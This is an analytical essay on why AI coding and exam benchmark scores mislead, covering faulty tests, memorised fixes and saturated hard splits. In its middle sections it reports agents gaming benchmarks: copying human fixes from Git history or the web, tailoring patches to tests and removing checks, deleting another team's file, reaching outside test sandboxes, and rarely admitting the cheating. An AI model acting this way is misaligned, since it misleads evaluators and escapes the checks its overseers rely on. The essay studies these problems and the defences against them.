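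The number of reviewers seems a likelier reason for the difference than the choice of tasks. With six engineers on a task, one is more likely to notice a mismatch between the description and the tests, and a single objection was enough to start a second check. If anything, tasks that five leading agents all failed should contain more faults than tasks that one model failed now and then, but Brand and Denain found a lower rate. They were not lenient either, and counted a task as invalid because its issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. Engineers can reasonably disagree about how much an agent should infer from a short bug report, so any count of faulty tasks depends partly on the reviewers' judgment.

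### Why scores passed the apparent ceiling

The audit seems to put a limit on what honest work can score. If the 82 faulty tasks reject every sound repair and the other 418 accept every sound repair, the highest score is

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

In February 2026 this looked like a good explanation for the slowdown, because the best score, 80.9%, was less than three points below the limit. But scores soon started to climb again. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, up from 80.8% for its predecessor, according to the technology site All Things How. The table combines that figure with those that R&D World (2026) collected from Anthropic's documents. Its last column shows the minimum number of the 82 faulty tasks each model passed, assuming it passed all 418 others.

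| Model | Score on Verified | Tasks passed, of 500 | Fewest faulty tasks passed, of 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 438 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 470 | about 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 478 | about 60 |

Mythos 5 therefore passed at least 70% of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously faulty. At least one of the two assumptions behind the ceiling must be wrong, unless the models passed those tasks without legitimately solving them.

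The first assumption, that faulty tasks reject every sound repair, is too strong. OpenAI called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some repairs could still pass. A repair can pass tests that are too wide if it goes beyond the request, or tests that are too narrow if it happens to match the original repair. A stronger model may pass both kinds more often because it studies the surrounding code more thoroughly and better predicts what the project's programmers would have written.

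A model can also pass by remembering the original fix from its training data. OpenAI suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, adding them to the 418 gives a score of 89.8%, well above the supposed ceiling. The total alone can't show how many of these passes came from memory and how many from good guesses.

The second assumption, that correct patches pass the tests for the other 418 tasks, has some support. OpenAI left 362 tasks out of the audit because o3 solved them consistently, so the tests for those tasks accept at least some patches. But o3 may have remembered some of those fixes too. If so, a model that had never seen them could fail a few of the tasks even with correct patches, which would put its real limit below 83.6%.

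A model can score above 83.6%, but at least some of its passes must then come from tasks with known faults. Such a score doesn't prove that the model has memorized answers. The faults matter most when the leading models have similar scores. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview differ by 1.6 points, or eight tasks, and all eight could be faulty. If every model failed all the faulty tasks, each would lose the same number of points and the ranking wouldn't change. But when models pass some faulty tasks and fail others, the results on those tasks can change which model ranks first.

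A few tasks also fail for technical reasons, such as tests that need network access, so Epoch AI excludes 16 of them. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later repaired the rest and used all 500. The effect is usually small, since agents run elsewhere had solved 11 of the 16 tasks Epoch AI excludes.

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

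OpenAI recommended Pro as a benchmark for less than five months. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited Pro in much the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on July 8, 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

This time the audit started with an automated filter rather than one model's failures. The filter examined the task descriptions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code repeatedly ran tests and investigated common failures, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged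 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups:

- Overly strict tests require details of implementation that the description doesn't specify, as in the Pylint task.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer, as in the SymPy task.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users must be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.
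- Misleading descriptions contradict the tests or point toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project whose description calls for one space where the hidden test expects two.

Tasks whose main flaw is a low-coverage test should still count toward the ceiling, because such a test doesn't stop a sound solution from passing. The first review put 4.1% of the benchmark mainly in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Subtracting all the broken tasks, including these, would set the ceiling too low, at 72.6% from the first review and 65.9% from the second, both far below the best score.

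| | AI agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, mainly low-coverage | about 30 | about 69 |
| Tasks likely to reject sound work | about 170 | about 180 |
| Limit if they reject all sound work | about 77% | about 75% |

After this correction, the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks unfairly reject sound solutions. They disagreed mostly about tests that are too lenient. The engineers often gave one task several labels, so some tasks in the low-coverage group may also reject sound solutions, which would lower the limit slightly.

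The top score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, some 25 to 35 more than either limit allows. As with Verified, good guesses or remembered fixes could account for the excess. The score also includes an unknown number of incomplete solutions that passed low-coverage tests, so it could understate the agent's performance on strictly tested tasks while overstating it on loosely tested ones.

OpenAI may have undercounted the lenient tests. Its reviewers never looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter did not select, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. A test that nearly every model passes leaves few such records, even if it accepts poor work.

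Outside evidence also points to lenient grading. Datacurve, a startup, reported in May 2026 that Pro had accepted wrong answers 8.5% of the time, according to The Machine Herald's *DeepSWE Benchmark Puts GPT-5.5 First* (2026). That is close to the engineers' 9.4%, but OpenAI counted tasks, while Datacurve counted verdicts. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, at the time. In mid-June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents, after some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history.

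Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) argues that the audit undermines every purchase based on Pro scores that year. That claim is too strong when the models' scores are far apart. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, a gap of about 77 tasks. The broken tasks could easily produce a gap of two or three percentage points, but they would have to favor Claude Opus 4.8 heavily to produce all of this one.

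Differences in testing conditions can matter as much as the tests' faults. In their developers' own reports, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. When CAIS ran both models with the same simple scaffold, Opus 4.6 came out ahead, 56.7% to 50.5%.

Anthropic has since moved away from both benchmarks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, still covers Verified and Pro. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, keeps Pro but drops Verified. The benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model released in November, omits both and instead gives scores of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2. Epoch AI still publishes results on Verified but labels the benchmark "Flawed".

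### Patches that pass but would not be merged

OpenAI's audit of Verified dealt mostly with good patches that fail the tests. In March 2026 METR published a study of patches that pass them. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in Verified, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed patches as they would a normal pull request, either accepting each one or requesting changes.

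The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models on 95 tasks. The models ranged from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed and were included as a check. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They knew that automated tests had passed, but could not run tests themselves, and METR told them to ignore the usual requirement that a pull request include new tests.

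Maintainers can disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR included 47 original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, among the patches the maintainers reviewed. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

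Five models each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts, or about 56%, passed the tests. The unadjusted merge rate was on average 34.9 points lower, or about 21%. The adjustment divides this rate by 0.68, which raises it to about 31%, slightly more than half of the test score. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in the sample of patches.

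The adjustment could be wrong in either direction. Some maintainers may have recognized the human fixes and accepted them for that reason, which would make the 68% too high. Project standards may also have risen since the fixes were merged, which would make the 68% too low for judging whether the patches met the standards of their time. METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches.

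METR found a similar result with a looser criterion. Maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR counted patches rated above 80% as successes. About 85% of the human fixes met this threshold. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automated tests, so minor style objections can't explain the whole gap.

METR's check of the 31 failed patches is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. If 16% of the tasks in Verified have serious faults, one would expect more. But the sample is small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. The three projects in the sample also don't include Pylint, or Django and SymPy, which supply a large part of the benchmark. The results could also differ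 because OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject good work, and such a test doesn't count as a misjudgment in METR's check if the patch it rejected was bad anyway.

Some rejections in METR's study are not false positives in the strict sense. The maintainers sorted their reasons into failure to fix the issue, damage to other code, and poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. In the first two cases, a defective patch passed the tests. In the third, the patch may have fixed the bug, which is all that SWE-bench requires. The mix of reasons varied between models. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models, and the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in quality, which the benchmark's tests barely measure.

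The benchmark runs only a limited set of regression tests, so a patch can pass even if it breaks other code. Brand and Denain cite Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' full test suites and found that some accepted patches had broken something else.

The study gives weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results can't show how many passing patches a maintainer would merge from a model that scores 95%.

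METR also warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a pull request after a reviewer objects. Better instructions might also remove many of the complaints about style and conventions. METR suggests a future study could let both agents and people revise their work and compare how long each takes to produce a finished patch.

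## How a score can be earned without the skill

An agent can pass a task without the ability the task is supposed to test. The answer may have been in its model's training data. The agent may also find the answer during the run, on the web or in files that the evaluator left in the environment. NIST calls this "solution contamination" in a December 2025 review of its own agent tests. Or the agent may produce a result that satisfies the grader without doing the task, which NIST calls "grader gaming". Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others. A task written after a model was trained can't be in that model's training data, but its answer may still be in a configuration file that the agent can open.

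### Answers remembered from training

The SWE-bench tasks and their fixes come from public code that many developers use for training. When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it published a test of what three models remembered: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The test ran as follows for each task:

1. GPT-5 acted as the questioner. It received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
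2. It questioned the target model for up to 15 turns. It could vary the instructions and the question, and could write the opening words of the target's answer.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the answer contained, and graded the leak from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could then change its approach.
4. In each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.
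5. People reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI published one such case for each model. In the clearest, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of the Django username task, and it described the problem and reproduced the whole gold patch, including the line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received an excerpt from the description of another Django task, in which a login function queried the database even when it had no username. It named the right file and function and gave the exact condition that the human fix had added, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the remembered check a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another field name. Its version would reject a login that supplied an email address in that field.

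Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The human fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the public source code before the fix and in the codebase that an agent receives. The quotation is good evidence that the model had memorized parts of Astropy, but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI had first become suspicious during ordinary runs. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It inferred that the code it was given was probably older, and added the parameter because it expected the hidden tests to check for it. The information seems to have come from Django's release notes, not the patch. A model could therefore still learn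 about `edit_only` even if its developer removed every copy of SWE-bench from the training data.

The probe shows that all three models had seen some of the benchmark's material, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks leaked strongly, and that count would be hard to convert into points anyway. GPT-5 had the answer and 15 turns to draw it out of the tested model, so it may have recovered memories that would never surface in a normal run. A model may also benefit from having seen a patch it can't recite. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but not by how much. To measure the effect, an evaluator would need equally hard tasks that the model had not seen, and those are difficult to find among old public bug fixes.

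The same probe found fewer and less severe leaks in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete patch. But an agent working on Pro often did not need to remember the fix.

### Answers left in the environment

Software projects commonly use Git, a program that stores every past version of their code. A SWE-bench Pro environment contained a project as it was before a human fix, but its Git history still included that fix. An agent could search the history and copy it. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found Claude models doing this in May 2026.

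The AI developer Poolside noticed the problem when the score of a model in training rose by about 20% over a weekend, to roughly 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin trace the gain to the version history. They found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and a milder form of it in SWE-bench Multilingual.

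Copying was common by 2026, though it had been rare a year earlier. In the runs of SWE-bench Verified that NIST reviewed, o3 looked up a newer version of the code in two of 498 tasks, and the four other models never used that method successfully. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a later audit by Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own model, Composer. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web. It also found that 9% of all runs had searched the version history.

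Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The rate of copying overstates how much copying inflates a score. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were copied, they account for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 points without access to the fixes. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself, and perhaps more, because the restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web. Its score with open access is well above the limit of 75% to 77% implied by OpenAI's counts of broken tasks, while its score under the restrictions is below that limit. Copying could therefore explain how some agents exceeded it.

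Leaks can also change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 79.2% to 79.0% with open access, but trailed it by 71.6% to 75.2% with the restrictions in place.

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, later checked a wider range of models in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). Language models judged 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A pass counted as a violation only if the transcript contained evidence of a specific exploit, a knowing choice to use it and a connection to the grade. On matched sets of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then dropped to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

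Most of the drop came from agents copying less from the version history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because the Anthropic figures cover at most 49 tasks and the runs differed in how much of the history and the web an agent could reach.

To address the leak, CAIS changed its test setup so that the agent gets a fresh repository with a single saved version, and the original history returns only for grading. The setup also blocks GitHub's main addresses. CAIS warns that other copies of the benchmark may still have the flaw, so two agents with scores labeled "SWE-bench Pro" may not have had the same access to the answers.

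Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The leak may not explain all of that change, because the two benchmarks also have different tasks. Artificial Analysis soon replaced DeepSWE too, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three other benchmarks for version 2.1.

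### Results that satisfy only the grader

A grader usually checks for a sign that the agent did the work, which some agents can produce without doing it. The security benchmark CVE-Bench requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a server's software, and its grader checks for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. NIST found several models that caused the effect without using the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with patches that were tailored to the tests or removed existing checks from the code. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of the benchmarks NIST examined, but attempts were much more common.

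*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (2026) introduced BenchJack, an automated system that searches benchmarks for exploitable flaws. It found 219 in ten popular agent benchmarks. Luo and colleagues report that it scored nearly 100% on nine of them without solving the intended tasks. They also cite an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, in which an attacker given only the task description could cheat on 16%. BenchJack probably did far better because it focuses on a benchmark's design, where one flaw can affect every task.

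Both audits measure what a benchmark permits, but agents in normal use may never try it. Several groups measured how often they do, and the table shows how much the rate depends on the setting. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute examined runs on its security tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates from those runs for five models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) put agents in teams and told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 20 models on ordinary tasks.

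| Source | What counts as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Any detected attempt to go outside the task's rules | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| *BAITBENCH* | Exploiting a planted shortcut | 57.1% of runs |
| Vaid | Cheating to pass a check, in the first round | 33% of agents |
| Gray Swan | Any cheating during the task | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model |

Gray Swan averaged each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

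None of these rates translates directly into points on a benchmark. Gray Swan also counts harm unrelated to a score, such as when an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. AISI includes failed attempts, which leave a score unchanged. But if a grader has a weakness and models' rates differ as much as Gray Swan's do, a model that cheats more could easily outscore one that programs better.

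It is also unclear whether stronger models cheat more. Violations on SWE-bench Pro rose over several model generations and then fell, while AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating. The amount of cheating seems to depend heavily on the opportunities in the test. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 METR result in which o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring code in the first set.

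### What the defences cost

A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark builders put in their files so that model developers can keep those files out of training data. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings, but it did not test how well this works. The method would have done little for SWE-bench, because the websites of the projects it takes tasks from carry the fixes and release notes without any canary. Outsiders can still read the tasks and rerun the test, but they have to trust that the developer did the filtering.

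Private tasks keep answers out of training data more reliably, as long as they stay private. Gray Swan withholds its test items for this reason, and Jain prefers benchmarks made from non-public code partly because agents can then use the web normally. Newly written tasks, unlike those collected from old bug fixes, have no human solution already online. Neither measure prevents grader gaming, and NIST found its CVE-Bench cases of gaming on a version that included private tasks. There is also no good evidence that keeping tasks private delays saturation.

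Scores on a private benchmark are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench because it could read the tasks, which outsiders can't do with a private set. The owner may also have an interest in the result. Cursor, for example, sells a model and runs its own private benchmark, CursorBench. NIST suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest. Outsiders can then inspect the method, but they still have to trust the owner about the remaining tasks.

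Evaluators can also use tasks dated after a model's training. This rules out memory of the specific fix if the developer gives the training dates correctly, but an agent with web access can still find a published fix during the run. Each time a new model comes out, outsiders who want to compare it with an earlier one must rerun both on new tasks or accept that the newer model may have seen the old tasks.

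Limits on network access have the best supporting evidence, which comes from Cursor's before-and-after scores, but they are hard to get right. When Poolside blocked GitHub, some agents turned to web archives and package registries, and Adams and colleagues note that the block also interfered with installation and grading. Some tasks need the web, including one that requires the agent to download a video. NIST runs programming tests fully offline, while its security tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

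Closing one route to an answer may leave another open. In one of Scale AI's repairs, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the answer through the version history and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked. In a new run, however, one of seven attempts read a second copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment. They therefore recommend testing each repair with fresh runs as well as replaying the old exploit. In another case, three models had copied a robot description from the web. Without network access, Fable 5 made the only successful attempt out of nine, so the task was much harder than its earlier results suggested.

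A few agents have gone beyond the test environment. During an AISI test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a security evaluation.

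Outsiders can easily check network limits if the evaluator publishes the settings, but evaluators often don't. NIST had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it learned this only by reading transcripts the others had posted.

Telling agents not to cheat is easy, but the results are mixed. Poolside measured a decrease in cheating when it added such an instruction for a model that cheated often. In *BAITBENCH*, warnings lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Clear rules still give an evaluator firmer grounds for failing a run that breaks them.

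Enforcing those rules usually means reading transcripts, which can reveal all three problems if the agent's reasoning or actions show signs of them. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, which it says delays reliable results. Asking the model is no substitute, because the models AISI tested described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

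Automated judges speed up the checking of runs but still miss cases, and people don't always agree on which passes are legitimate. When two members of Scale AI's team labeled 39 passing runs, they disagreed on five. NIST's judges became more reliable once they could compare runs with the intended solution, but outsiders often don't have that solution.

An outsider can do this checking only if the evaluator shares the transcripts. The SWE-bench project posts them for entries on its leaderboard, so when users discovered the version-history leak in Verified, others could assess its effect on past scores. But transcripts of successful runs contain working solutions, which can end up in the next model's training data once they are public.

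## How harder test sets are chosen

Once the leading agents have similar scores on a benchmark, someone usually builds a hard split, a subset or new version made up of difficult tasks. The builders pick tasks using a sign of difficulty they can observe in advance, such as how long a task takes people or whether current models fail it. Their choice of sign affects how low the first scores are, how many faulty tasks get into the set, and which models start at a disadvantage.

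### Signs of difficulty

Hard tasks can be selected by how long they take people, which doesn't depend on any model. For example, the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that developers expected to take more than an hour form a hard split. Such subsets tend to be small, and a task may take people a long time because it is tedious or badly described, even if it isn't hard.

Size is easier to measure. SWE-bench Pro favors larger code changes than its predecessor, and OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents that operate a computer, consists of 108 long workflows. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Renaming a function in forty files is easy, even though it produces a large patch. The fix for Django's username bug replaces just one symbol, but it requires some knowledge of how pattern matching treats line breaks.

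Other builders compare the scores of people with different training. GPQA Diamond contains the 198 hardest questions from a science exam. PhD-level experts get 65% right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. Testing experts also helps catch errors in the answer key, because the key is probably right when a specialist independently reaches the same answer.

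Rewriting existing tasks to make them harder can introduce errors. *VeRA* (2026) generated new versions of competition mathematics problems, along with programs that compute the answers. All 220 ordinary versions passed an expert audit, but only 1,733 of the 2,299 harder versions (75%) passed at first. Another 454 passed after repairs.

Builders can also renew the pool continually, as LiveCodeBench does by adding recent problems from programming contests. This limits leaks, but contest problems don't necessarily get harder as models improve. LiveCodeBench still had a high saturation index, 0.77, in the study by Akhtar and colleagues.

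The cheapest method is to run current models and keep whatever they fail. Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark made this way.

### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered a prize pool of $500,000 for difficult questions, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. Before a question could go to human reviewers, the submission system tried it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question, where models can guess, went forward only if they did worse than chance on average. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

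Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on the questions, and the organizers and trained experts decided which to accept. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. That is enough time to see whether a question is clear and has a single short answer, but probably not to redo a research-level derivation.

The exam appeared in January 2025, and its organizers offered rewards for error reports until March. In April they removed the confirmed errors and settled on 2,500 questions. Phan and colleagues also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool and incorrectly without one. They checked these by hand and dropped any whose answer was easy to find online.

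The filter guaranteed that the first scores would be low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. The highest score was 13.4%, from o3-mini, which was tested only on the text questions.

### Why a filter on failures collects errors

A model is marked wrong when it can't work out the answer, but also when it answers correctly and the answer key is wrong. Keeping only the questions that models fail therefore selects for both hard questions and questions with incorrect keys.

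Suppose 100 tasks in a pool of 1,000 are broken and reject every correct answer, and a model solves 80% of the 900 sound tasks. The model fails all 100 broken tasks and 180 sound ones. If those 280 failures become the harder test set, about 36% of its tasks are broken, so even a perfect agent could score only about 64%.

In general, if a share *b* of the pool is broken and the model solves a share *s* of the sound tasks, then

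broken share of the hard split = *b* / [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)]

A stronger filtering model makes the split worse, because it removes more of the sound tasks and leaves all of the broken ones:

| Sound tasks the model solves | Broken share of the split | Highest honest score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 80% | 36% | 64% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 95% | 69% | 31% |

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that 59.4% of the tasks o3 did not solve consistently were broken, so a harder test set made from those tasks would have contained more broken tasks than valid ones.

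Keeping only the questions that models fail can leave many errors even in a carefully written pool. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam passed this filter. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed, the filter would have raised the share of wrong keys to about 16%. The true starting rate is unknown, and several attempts may have been versions of one question.

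Checking only the tasks that remain after the filter takes less work than checking the whole pool, but the check has to be thorough. In the example with 280 failures, reviewers would need to catch 80 of the 100 broken tasks just to bring their share of the split back to the original 10%.

The formula covers only tasks whose graders reject good work. If a grader is too lenient, models tend to pass the task, and the filter removes it. A split made from tasks that models failed should therefore have a lower rate of false positives and a higher rate of false negatives than the original pool, which makes its scores more likely to understate what agents can do.

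### What happens on a second try

Chance also affects which tasks a model fails. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. On one run it fails about 500, and a benchmark builder makes a hard split from those. If the same model tries the split again, its score will rise from 0% to about 50%, although the model hasn't changed and the tasks are no harder than the rest of the pool.

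The rebound is smaller when tasks differ in difficulty. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the pool, it will pass about a third of the tasks it failed once when it runs them again. If the builder keeps only tasks the model failed *k* times in a row, the expected score on the next run is 1/(*k* + 2), or about 17% after four failures. Repeated runs therefore make a filter better at finding difficult tasks, but they don't filter out broken tasks, because the model fails those every time.

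Rebound scores can look like progress if a builder compares a model's filtering run with a later run. The filter also puts the models it used at a disadvantage, because a new model of equal ability will pass and fail different tasks by chance and so will usually score higher on the split than the model whose failures defined it. This could explain part of o3-mini's lead over o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, since o3-mini was released too late to be used in the filtering.

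The rebound on that exam was small because most of its questions were much too hard for the models of 2024. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores of the models used to filter the questions to randomness in their answers. They kept questions that models sometimes got right, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

### Disputed answers and corrected versions

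In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for research, used human reviewers and an AI system to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) against published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

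In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues replied with their own figures. Before release, they had asked students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse's audit, found 18% disagreement. That review used several experts per question, and sometimes one knew of an old paper or a basic concept that settled the answer. If one expert's objection had been enough to count a question as disputed, the rate would have been 25%.

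The reply explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%, and it is fair about obscure questions, where one reviewer can easily be wrong. Even so, more than one answer in seven across the exam is still in dispute, which Phan and colleagues consider normal for a difficult expert-level benchmark. Disputed answers matter more here than on an easy benchmark because they can make up a large part of the remaining failures by the time models score 60%.

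Researchers at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They confirmed 668 as correct, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the number of revisions overstates how far the errors distorted results.

One of the wrong answers in the key concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose the next piece of text for the main model to accept or reject. The question was how often the main model would accept the proposals if the two models were identical. The key gave a rate below 100%, on the grounds that hardware introduces small numerical differences. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, and Zhai and colleagues changed the key to match. Under the original key, a model that answered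 correctly would have been marked wrong.

They tested models on the text questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only questions where the problem or the answer changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
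| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

All five models did better on the corrected questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. These questions had looked harder than average before correction but were somewhat easier afterward, as one would expect if many of them had passed the filter because of their errors.

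The table also allows a rough estimate of how common the errors were. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the revised questions and 7.8 points overall. If the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up about 26% of the test, and the figures for most other models imply nearly the same share.

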